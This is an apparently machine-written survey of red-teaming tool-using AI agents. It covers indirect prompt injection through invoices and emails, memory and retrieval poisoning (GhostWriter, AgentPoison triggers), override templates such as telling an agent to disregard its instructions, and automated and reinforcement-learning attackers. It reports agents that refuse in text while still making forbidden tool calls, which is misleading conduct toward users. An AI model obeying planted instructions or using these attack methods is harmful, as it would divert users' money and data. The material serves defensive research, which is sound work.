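# Red-teaming AI agents that use tools and outside information: methods and the measurement of attack success

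## How tool-using agents work and why attacking them differs from attacking a chatbot

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. At each step the model chooses a tool, such as a web search, an email client or a payment system. The software runs the tool, the model reads the result, and the loop repeats until the task ends. These agents write code, answer email, book travel and move money.

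Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. Researchers first red-teamed language models as chatbots. Their usual measure, the attack success rate (ASR), comes from that work and is the share of attack attempts that succeed. ASR is harder to interpret for agents, because an agent reads text its user did not write and takes actions its user may not be able to undo.

### The agent loop

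OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a well-documented example. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the harness, the software around the model, first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. The model then outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call with particular arguments. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model outputs a message to the user with no tool call.

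Each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, so whatever the agent has read stays in the model's input for the rest of the task, or until the prompt grows too long and the harness replaces it with a condensed version. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Many agents also write out some reasoning before each call. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual pattern, ReAct, as a cycle of thought, action and observation.

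Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to email and a bank account to pay the invoices in the inbox. The model's first output might be a short plan and a call to the email tool. The harness appends the list of messages to the prompt. The model then outputs a call to open the first invoice, and the harness appends its full text. The model copies the supplier's name, the amount and the account number from that text into a payment call, and the harness appends the bank's confirmation. The model repeats these steps for the remaining invoices, then outputs a message to the user saying that it has paid the bills.

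Suppose an outsider controls one of those invoices and wants the assistant to send money to the outsider's account. The outsider has no password and cannot type instructions to the assistant, but the assistant will read the full invoice while doing a job that consists of sending money.

Many harnesses also search a store of company documents, or notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions, and paste the matching passages into the prompt. When the model chooses its next step, its input may contain the developer's rules, the user's request, three emails, a page from the company handbook and a note from last month, one after another.

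### One stream of text

The harness records where each piece of text came from, but the model gets a cruder record. A template turns the conversation into a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), with special markers to show where each message begins and what kind it is. Hofer and colleagues point out that only these markers distinguish the developer's instructions from the text of an email. The architecture has no separate channel for trusted text, so the outsider's invoice goes through the same computation as the user's request to pay it.

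In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts prompt injection with a similar attack on databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and badly written sites would run them. Programmers fixed the problem by sending the query and the visitor's input separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. This fix has no equivalent in a language model, which only predicts the next token from the text so far. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that someone without them can manipulate it into using. He thinks developers may never be able to fully prevent prompt injection and should plan for what happens when an attack succeeds.

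Developers train models to give some sources more weight than others. Bolin lists the roles in OpenAI's interface from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, says such training reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, and that researchers have tested it mainly on models outside any deployed agent. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers labels and warnings in the prompt useful engineering, but not a hard security boundary. *AgentSecBench* (2026) observes that distinctions a security proof would express as access rules often exist in an agent only as prose in the prompt.

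*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how role markers affect a model internally. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell, from a model's internal activations, which role marker surrounds a piece of text. They used identical text under every marker, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marker itself. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening and found that the style of the model's reasoning outweighed its marker. The classifiers identified the reasoning as reasoning with 85% probability when the markers were correct, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when the researchers marked the entire conversation as user text.

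That conversation involved one fairly small open model, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. They also found that the measured confusion predicts whether an attack succeeds. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2% where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Models resist a good deal of planted text. In one of the same paper's experiments, a plain fake command hidden in a web page succeeded in 0–2% of attempts against all but one of the models, and in 26% against the other. But this resistance is not guaranteed, and a tester has to find out whether resistance to familiar attacks carries over to unfamiliar ones.

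*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would allow false data to corrupt the arguments of a tool call. The outsider with the invoice may not need to write any instructions. They could copy a real supplier's invoice and change the account number. An agent that ignored every command in the document and did exactly what its user asked would still send the outsider the money.

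### From one reply to a chain of actions

The chatbot version of the attack success rate has a clean definition. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, set out to make attacks on chatbots comparable, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. An attack method *g* produces *N* test cases, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with *n* = *N*, each meant to draw a harmful behaviour *y* out of a target model *f*. The model writes a completion of up to *T* tokens for each test case. A classifier *c* then returns 1 if the completion shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not:

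$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

The setup assumes that the model always picks its most likely next token, so each test case has exactly one completion to judge. Earlier papers had not standardised *T*, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the choice of *T* could shift the result by up to 30% under the matching rules then in use. They fixed *T* at 512.

The formula covers only one exchange of text. It has no term for a third party, a tool or the state of a bank account, and attacks on agents depend on these.

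| | Attacking a chatbot | Attacking an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Usually the user | The user, or an outsider whose text the agent reads |
| Where the attack enters | The user's message | The user's message, an email, a web page, a tool result, a stored document or a saved memory |
| What testers judge | One reply | A series of tool calls and the changes they leave behind |
| What must go right for the attacker | The model writes the forbidden text | The agent reads the attack, acts on it and completes every necessary call with the right arguments |
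| What the harm depends on | What the reply contains | The agent's permissions and the state of the environment |

The outsider controls only the words on an invoice, which is less of the input than a hostile chatbot user controls. Hofer and colleagues write the agent's input as **x** = *C*(**x**_fixed, **x**_adv), where **x**_adv is the attacker's text, **x**_fixed is the system prompt, the user's request and the tool definitions, and *C* is whatever process embeds the one in the other. The outsider also has an advantage over the chatbot user, because **x**_fixed already describes the payment tool and the format of its arguments, so the planted text can rely on those details without containing them. Hofer and colleagues think this partly explains why an attack that works on one task often works on others.

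The number of steps, however, makes the attack harder to complete. For the money to move, the agent has to open the right email, treat the planted text as an instruction, call the payment tool with the outsider's account number, and get past any confirmation screen. An agent can follow the planted instruction and still fail at a later step. If each of the four steps went the attacker's way nine times in ten, independently, the whole attack would succeed about two times in three.

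How much an attacker gains depends on the agent's permissions. David C describes the worst case as whatever would happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. If the assistant can read invoices but not pay them, the attacker can spoil a summary. If it can make payments, the loss depends on the balance and on whether the bank requires approval before paying someone new. Limits can also vary between tools within one agent. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers the built-in command-line tool, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own restrictions.

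### Direct misuse, indirect prompt injection and knowledge poisoning

In direct misuse, the user is the attacker. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to pay a made-up invoice from a company he secretly owns. This is the agent attack most similar to a chatbot jailbreak, in which a user tries to get a model to produce prohibited content despite its safety training. One might therefore expect a model that refuses a request in conversation to refuse it when it has tools as well.

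In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation on five open-weight models. They wrote matched prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law that made the same harmful request in plain chat and with tools available. Twenty small programs checked the tool calls for forbidden features, such as a blank authorisation field on a transfer. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call once it had tools. Command R's low rate is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

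Some of the gap may come from wording, because the prompts for the tool condition name the tools to use and the chat prompts do not. The harness was also minimal, with no memory or planning, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters. However, Cartagena and Teixeira, in *Mind the GAP* (2026), found a similar problem in a stronger model, which sometimes wrote a refusal and attempted the forbidden call anyway. Under prompts that encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did this in 211 of its 266 text refusals (79%). A tester who scored only the replies would have recorded all 266 as safe.

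In indirect prompt injection, as in the planted invoice example, the user is honest and a third party puts instructions in material the agent reads. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, calls these attacks agent hijacking when they lead an agent into unintended, harmful actions. An early benchmark, InjecAgent (2024), tested 30 agents on 1,054 such cases. According to the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, an agent running on GPT-4 fell for roughly one in four, and for more when the attacker reinforced the planted instruction. Those figures are for an old model. The review also cautions that later studies used different agents, attacks and definitions of success, so comparing their percentages does not show a trend.

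Knowledge poisoning takes longer. The attacker plants an entry in a document store or in the agent's memory and waits for the agent to retrieve it. For example, in March the outsider might get a note about a supplier's "new bank details" into a shared folder that the assistant searches. When the user asks the assistant to pay the invoices in June, it looks up the supplier, finds the note and pays the wrong account. Every email in the inbox is genuine, so checking the inbox alone would not reveal the attack. The attacker also needs the search to return the planted entry at the right moment, but one entry can affect every later task that retrieves it.

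### AgentDojo

Most research on indirect prompt injection against agents uses *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) or similar test software. AgentDojo simulates four environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage; a Slack team chat; a travel agency; and a bank. Each contains invented data that the agent can read and change through tools. The earlier InjecAgent gave the model a single poisoned tool result and observed what it did next. In AgentDojo, the agent has to work out which tools to call and complete a full task, which can take up to 18 calls, and it encounters the attack along the way.

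AgentDojo has two kinds of task. A user task is a legitimate job, such as paying the bill in a text file. An attack goal is what the attacker wants the agent to do, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. These examples come from the banking environment, and together they closely resemble the invoice case. Within each environment, AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attack goal, and each pair is a scenario. The workspace environment has 40 user tasks and 6 attack goals, which makes 240 scenarios. Slack adds 105 (21 × 5), travel 140 (20 × 7) and banking 144 (16 × 9), for a total of 629.

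Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it. The software uses this list to put the attacker's text where the agent will encounter it, in an email body or a file that the task requires it to open. After the run, a short program compares the environment before and after to determine whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge too. They can also run the user tasks without an attack to see how well the agent does its ordinary work.

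The 2024 results show that an attack's success depends on the agent's own competence. Command R+ completed 25% of user tasks without an attack, and the standard attack achieved its goal in under 1% of scenarios. GPT-4o completed 69%, and the same attack succeeded in 48%. The weaker model often lacked the ability to carry out the attacker's task. The relationship was loose even then, since Claude 3 Opus completed 67% of tasks but the attack succeeded in only 11% of scenarios. More recent work gives no reason to think that capable models are easier targets in general. In June 2026 Hofer and colleagues reported that their strongest automated method had a success rate of 45% against the small open model Qwen3-4B and about 5% against GPT-5.

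One attack goal in the travel environment never succeeded against GPT-4o. It required the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email the user's personal information to the attacker, and the agent often did only one. The official score for such a run is zero, even though either action alone could harm the user.

AgentDojo also shows why removing tools is only a partial defence. In one defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside material, and the rest are then removed. This lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs to send or change something. But in 17% of the scenarios, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack. For example, an assistant that pays invoices must be able to make payments, and an attacker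 can carry out the attack with that same ability.

Other testers have since extended AgentDojo. CAISI fixed bugs and added attack goals with more serious consequences: running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. Its staff frequently got an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do these things. By 2026, AgentDojo had grown to more than 900 combinations of user task and attack goal.

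The original design left out cases where a user gives the agent several tasks over time without clearing what it has already read, which matter for real assistants. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an injection could then tell the agent to wait. For example, the agent might read the outsider's message on Monday, while summarising email without access to a payment tool, and act on it on Thursday when the user asks it to pay the bills.

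## How red teams find attacks on agents

A red team testing an agent has to decide what the attack text will say. The team can reuse wording that has fooled other agents, invite people to invent something new, run a program that searches for wording, or train a model to write attacks. An attack is static if testers fix the text before they know which system they will face, and adaptive if they develop or adjust it against that particular system. Adapting requires feedback, so how well an attacker can adapt depends largely on what they can see after a failed try.

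### Fixed templates

A template is a short passage with a gap for the attack goal. AgentDojo comes with several. One simply gives the order, one tells the agent to disregard its earlier instructions, and one imitates a system message. The tester fills the gap, plants the text and runs the agent. Because the outcome has no effect on the next attack, templates need only one run per scenario and are easy to repeat on another model.

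*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) tested six attack templates on 949 AgentDojo scenarios. The best template for each model succeeded in 23.6% of scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.5% against GPT-4.1-nano, but none exceeded 1.6% against GPT-5-nano. Which of two models is more vulnerable can also depend on the template. The template that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions succeeded in 13.0% of scenarios against GPT-4.1-nano and 1.6% against Gemini. Another template, called Important Instructions, succeeded slightly more often against Gemini (23.6%) than against GPT-4.1-nano (20.2%).

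Developers can also train a model to resist this kind of text, as they did with Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model fine-tuned to ignore planted instructions. On a set of hard AgentDojo tasks, five of the six templates never succeeded against it, and the sixth succeeded 3% of the time. An adaptive attack built by Chen and colleagues succeeded on 22% of attempts at the same tasks, so testing with the templates alone would have made the model seem almost immune when it was not.

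### Human competitions

People can invent attacks that no template contains, and a prize attracts many people to try. Gray Swan AI, a security company, has hosted two large public contests for attacks on agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the earlier one, which lasted a month and covered 44 scenarios. Red-teamers sent 1.8 million prompt injection attacks to agents running on 22 models, and more than 60,000 of these attacks got an agent to break the policy it was supposed to follow.

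About 3% of the attempts in the contest succeeded. Yet when Zou and colleagues built a benchmark from the contest data, its attacks succeeded almost every time against every agent they tested. The 3% averages over all attempts, including first guesses and failed experiments, while the benchmark's rate shows what an attacker could do with the contest's results. An agent's robustness was only weakly related to its model's size or capability.

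The second contest was the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which ran for three weeks in late 2025 with a prize pool of $40,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several of the companies whose models were attacked. Eighteen involved agents with tools such as email or shopping, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

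Each scenario opened partway through a conversation, with a gap in one email, file or web page for the participant to fill. Participants could read the conversation so far. They knew the exact tool call they had to cause and which tools the agent had already used, but not the full tool definitions. They could read the agent's response, revise their text as often as they liked, and submit it for judging when it seemed to work. An attack counted only if it caused the harmful action and the agent's final reply didn't give it away. The harmful actions were close to the agent's job. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent sorting a user's email mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

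Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this favors the attacker, since the outsider with the invoice would not normally see the user's conversation. But the agent acted for only one turn, so participants could not build up an attack over a longer exchange.

Success rates over all attempts ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover 37 scenarios and exclude a four-scenario trial round. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios and on Opus in 13. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with ordinary tools, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. The organisers turned off extended reasoning in most of the models, which may have made some of them easier to attack. In a later test, 35% of attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it.

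That later test measured transfer, meaning whether an attack that works on one model also works on others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus. So a red team that wants widely usable attacks should probably look for them on the most resistant model it can reach. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next, which may explain some of the transfer. Many attacks also failed when rerun on the same model they had originally worked on.

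Participants chose their own targets, so effort was uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 received 12,000. A few skilled people also had a disproportionate influence on the results. The most widely effective group of near-identical attacks accounted for 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models, all written by one person, who told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Without that person, several models' attack success rates might have been lower.

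Dziemian and colleagues nonetheless think the ranking mostly reflects differences between the models. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 different attackers, and a model's attack success rate did not correlate with how many people had attacked it. This evidence is convincing for the two ends of the ranking, where success rates differ by a factor of 17, but less so for models ranked next to each other.

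A contest also covers only the goals and entry points its organisers thought of, on the models available at the time. Organisers have to recruit hundreds of people again to repeat it for each new model.

### Automated search

Red teams can rerun an automated search for attacks whenever a new model appears. Hofer and colleagues compared two search methods originally developed for jailbreaking chatbots, using the same 80 pairs of user task and attack goal from AgentDojo for both.

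The first, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs access to the model's weights. It places 15 tokens before a plain statement of the attack goal and 15 after it, then looks for the tokens **x**_adv that make a chosen response **y*** most likely:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}}^{*}=\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}}}P_\theta\big(\mathbf{y}^{*}\mid C(\mathbf{x}_{\text{fixed}},\mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

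Here *P*_θ is the probability that the model assigns to the response. Hofer and colleagues got better results when **y*** was a sentence in which the agent agrees to carry out the goal than when it was the harmful tool call itself. At each of 800 steps, the program calculates which token swaps look likely to raise the probability, tries 256 of them and keeps the best. The feedback is useful even when the attack fails, because the probability can rise long before the agent does anything harmful. The finished attack looks like an order surrounded by gibberish.

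The other method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), only needs to be able to run the agent. One language model writes three injections, and a second model scores the agent's response to each from 1 to 10, giving credit for partial progress. The first model then reads the scores, the agent's replies and any tool calls, and writes three variations on each injection. The program keeps the best eight and repeats the process, up to five levels deep.

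Tree search did much better than gradient search. Against Qwen3-4B, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 23.0%, and took about 0.6 hours per run instead of 1.5. When each method had to produce a single attack that would work across many tasks, the success rates barely changed, but gradient search took about 22 hours and tree search 2.4.

Hofer and colleagues then replaced the gradient calculation with random token swaps. On the Slack and workspace tasks, random swaps succeeded about 33% of the time and gradients about 25%. Access to the weights, this attacker's main privilege, does not seem to have helped. They attribute the weak results to unstable optimisation at a reasonable computing budget, so a much larger budget might change the results.

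Gradient search on a small open model rarely produced attacks that worked on commercial models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher, at up to 7.7%. This fits the arena results, where attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

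Tree search depends heavily on the models that run it. When GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks instead of GPT-5, the success rate of the many-task version against Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. Safety training also caused some searches to fail. Among the GPT-5-mini searches that found no working attack, 37% ended with a blank injection because the model had refused to write one. Sometimes the model wrote injections that warned the agent not to trust them. Presenting the job as an authorised security test and penalising text that set off refusals cut the share of blank injections to 2%.

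The scoring model was unreliable as well. Only 52% of the attacks it marked as successful on Qwen3-4B had achieved the goal, and only 29% on GPT-5. It caught every real success, but its false positives made the search spend time on attacks that did not work. A low success rate from tree search may therefore mean that the agent is robust, that the attacking model was too cautious, or that the scoring model was inaccurate.

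The kind of attack that worked also varied with the target. Claims of authority and fake system notices often worked against Qwen3-4B on the first try, but GPT-5 mostly ignored them and continued the user's task. The attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 were made to fit that task.

*T-MAP* (2026) applies evolutionary search to direct misuse, in which a hostile user has to get the agent to carry out a series of harmful tool calls. The program keeps the best prompt found so far for each combination of eight kinds of harm and eight styles of attack, such as role-play, in a grid of 64 cells. It produces new attacks by altering these prompts.

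In each round, a language model compares a successful prompt from one cell with the current prompt in a weaker cell, and notes why the first worked and what limited the second. A second model uses these notes to write a new prompt for the weaker cell. It also uses a record of which tool calls have followed which, how often each step worked, and why steps failed. If the agent keeps getting an error because it tries to attach a file it has not yet downloaded, the second model can write a prompt that has the agent download the file first. The new prompt replaces the old one if it gets further.

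The search used 300 prompts in each of five test environments, with an agent running on GPT-5-mini. It filled 57.8% of the cells with a prompt that led the agent to carry out the harm in full, compared with 32.5% for an ordinary evolutionary search, which altered successful prompts without studying the agent's actions. *T-MAP* also found about 22 different harmful sequences of tool calls in each environment, while the ordinary search found 13. When the researchers removed the record of tool calls, the share of full successes fell from 58% to 46% and the share of runs that ended in tool errors nearly doubled. Some of the failures in a simpler search therefore occur because the attacker asked for something that could not work, not because the agent resisted.

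These percentages are for the best prompt in each cell, so they are not comparable with the rates for tree search. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, both wrote the prompts and judged the results, although its judgements correlated well with those of human raters (0.83). The test environments also lacked the permission checks and confirmation screens that many real agents have.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

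Tree search leaves the attacking model unchanged, so whatever it discovers on one task is lost unless someone feeds it back in. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes a batch of attacks, the software tests them, and training makes the more successful ones more likely next time. A common way to do this, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares the reward *R*ᵢ of each attack with the rest of its batch:

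$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Training makes the model more likely to produce attacks with a positive score and less likely to produce those with a negative score. But every attack in a batch may fail against a resistant agent, leaving all the rewards at zero and the model with nothing to learn from.

AutoInject, the adaptive attack that Chen and colleagues used on Meta-SecAlign-70B, deals with this by adding a term to the reward:

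$$R=\alpha\, r^{\text{sec}}+\beta\, r^{\text{util}}+\gamma\, r^{\text{pref}}$$

The attacker's reward has three parts, weighted by α, β and γ. *r*^sec records whether the agent achieved the attack goal, and *r*^util records whether it also finished the user's task. *r*^util is optional because a real outsider could rarely find out whether the task was finished. For *r*^pref, a separate language model compares the new attack with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to succeed. Two failed attacks can therefore get different rewards, so the attacker can improve before any attack succeeds.

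The attacking model has only 1.5 billion parameters and gets up to 260 tries per scenario. It succeeded in 58.0% of scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano, far above the best templates. But a template gets one try, so this comparison mixes the effects of better writing and more attempts. Chen and colleagues' results on AgentDojo's banking tasks help separate the two. The full method succeeded against GPT-5-nano 36.6% of the time. A version with no training and no comparison score, which just generated many attacks and kept the best, succeeded 17.4% of the time, so roughly half of the result came from trying many times. Against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, the untrained version succeeded 90.5% of the time and the full method 97.7%, so the training mattered mainly on the harder target.

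The paper also reports a lead over tree search on Qwen3-4B, 42.5% to 36.6%, but that lead depends on which tree search run is used for comparison. The 36.6% matches Hofer and colleagues' run with GPT-5-mini as the attacking model, and their run with GPT-5 reached 44.6%.

OpenAI has trained a much larger attacker, GPT-Red (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). It starts from the weights of GPT-5.5 and learns by self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defending models train against each other. In each round, the software picks a task, a defender, an attack goal and a place where outside text can enter. GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It writes an attack, tests it on the defender a limited number of times and revises it. After a test, it may receive a full record of what the defender did, often including the probability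 of each token.

GPT-Red then submits a final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that rely on anything a real outsider couldn't control, and these get no reward. For the rest, GPT-Red's reward depends on whether the defender carries out the attack's goal. Defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so refusing to do anything is a poor strategy. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

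This work took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent commercial models. Few other organisations could repeat it, and OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers by rebuilding the scenarios of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. Access to the target explains part of this gap. Wallace and colleagues found that ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without being able to test it. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still.

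The human figure also comes from people who divided three weeks among 13 models, and GPT-5.1 joined the contest only partway through. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red is not better than humans in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would miss. The arena could not show this, since it supplied the goal and the entry point in advance. The result does establish that, once someone has defined the scenario, a trained attacker can search it far more thoroughly than a crowd did. GPT-Red has also successfully attacked one live system, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

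### Whether more successful attacks mean better red-teaming

OpenAI built GPT-Red largely to produce training material. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red's success rate in the replicated arena fell below 4%. Many developers similarly collect successful attacks and train their agents to resist them. One might expect a tool that finds more successful attacks to produce a safer agent.

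*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested this assumption with two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer. The researchers ran both on 560 pairs of user task and attack goal. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the pairs and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained the model on each collection of attacks and attacked it with three methods not used in its training. They repeated the experiment with another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with two kinds of training. One rewarded the agent for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attack, and the other taught it to copy the actions it had taken when no attack was present.

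The table shows how many of 40 test scenarios the most successful of the three methods broke after training.

| Model and type of training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) |

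PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but with only 40 scenarios, differences of one or two could easily be due to chance. The Llama results are also a poor test of whether a bigger collection can be worse, because that model's two collections were almost the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671). The collections differed greatly in size only for Qwen3-4B, where the two kinds of training gave opposite results. Most of the evidence that a bigger collection can be worse therefore comes from one comparison, 19 against 11. The scenarios were also a hard test, because the researchers chose ones where simple attacks had already succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-4B, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

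The experiment better supports a weaker claim, that many more successful attacks do not necessarily make an agent noticeably safer. He and colleagues suggest that this is because both tools kept producing similar attacks. An attacker rewarded for every success has no incentive to abandon a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, and thousands of versions of that trick teach the agent to resist only that one.

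In late 2024, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* described how automated red-teamers tended either to repeat known strategies or to come up with new ones that did not work. Wallace and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-Red, which often settled on a narrow class of attacks when they trained it against a single defender. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses helped, because no single attack beat them all.

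PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage varied attacks, but the measures they use respond to wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker could satisfy these measures by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. PISmith encourages variety less once enough attacks succeed, which is when the attacker has more incentive to repeat them.

To look past the attacks' wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and grouped the descriptions into a list of techniques. A second model then rated how well the list explained a separate set of attacks, and they converted the ratings to a 0–1 scale. If a tool kept finding new techniques, its rating should have risen as its collection of attacks grew. RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stalled or drifted down after the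 early rounds.

The researchers' own attacker, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique not yet on the list, reached about 0.60 and 0.77. The comparison somewhat favours this attacker because it was trained with the same kind of rating. Help Net Security reports that nobody has yet checked the ratings against human judgement. He and colleagues do not claim that repetition is the only cause of the weaker defence.

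Red teams also lack an agreed way to count techniques. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the arena's attacks into 27 strategies, *T-MAP* counts distinct sequences of tool calls, and He and colleagues build a new list from the attacks they have collected. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another automated attacker, notes that earlier work offers no fixed set of injection techniques for comparing attackers, benchmarks and defences. Without such a set, a team can report the number of successful attacks far more easily than the number of different weaknesses it found.

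## Attacks through documents and memories the agent retrieves

An agent opens a planted invoice because the user's task requires it, but it sees a planted note in a document store only if its search retrieves that note over what may be thousands of other entries.

### How an agent selects stored text

Most harnesses select by similarity. A small model called an embedder turns each entry into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. When the user makes a request *q*, the embedder *E* converts that too, and the harness compares it with every entry *k*:

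$$\mathrm{sim}(q,k)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(k)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(k)\rVert}$$

The *K* highest-scoring entries go into the prompt, where *K* is often three to five. The score does not depend on who wrote an entry or whether it is true.

A note that names a supplier and mentions payment and bank details will therefore score highly when the user asks the assistant to pay that supplier, and poorly when the user asks about holiday dates. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an attack called GhostWriter that further improves the odds of retrieval. The attacker sorts a public collection of office emails by topic, finds the topic closest to the request they expect, and rewords the planted message until its average similarity to emails on that topic passes a threshold. In the paper's tests, the attacker used a different embedder from the agents, so the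 method does not require inside knowledge of the victim's store.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how often a planted memory stays dormant. They gave false memories to assistants running on six models, then opened new conversations in which a separate language model chose which memories to retrieve. That model retrieved the false memory in 90–95% of conversations on a related subject and 3–8% of unrelated ones. Some assistants instead put every memory in the prompt. Even then, an unrelated memory may have little effect. Once it was in the prompt, it changed the assistant's behaviour in at most 6% of conversations and in 6–17% of tasks with tools.

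### AgentPoison

Research on poisoning agents this way largely starts with Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*. Their attack uses a trigger, a short phrase that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the vector space. The planted entries contain the same phrase, so they are the nearest neighbours of any request that includes it. A search program looks for the phrase *x* that minimises

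$$-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-c_n\rVert+\frac{\lambda}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-\bar{E}(x)\rVert$$

Here *Q* is a set of sample requests, *q* ⊕ *x* is a request with the phrase inserted, and the *c*ₙ are the centres of *N* clusters of ordinary entries. *Ē*(*x*) is the average vector of the requests that contain the phrase. The first term pushes those requests away from ordinary entries, and the second draws them closer to one another. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The program also requires the phrase to read fairly naturally and to make the harmful action likely.

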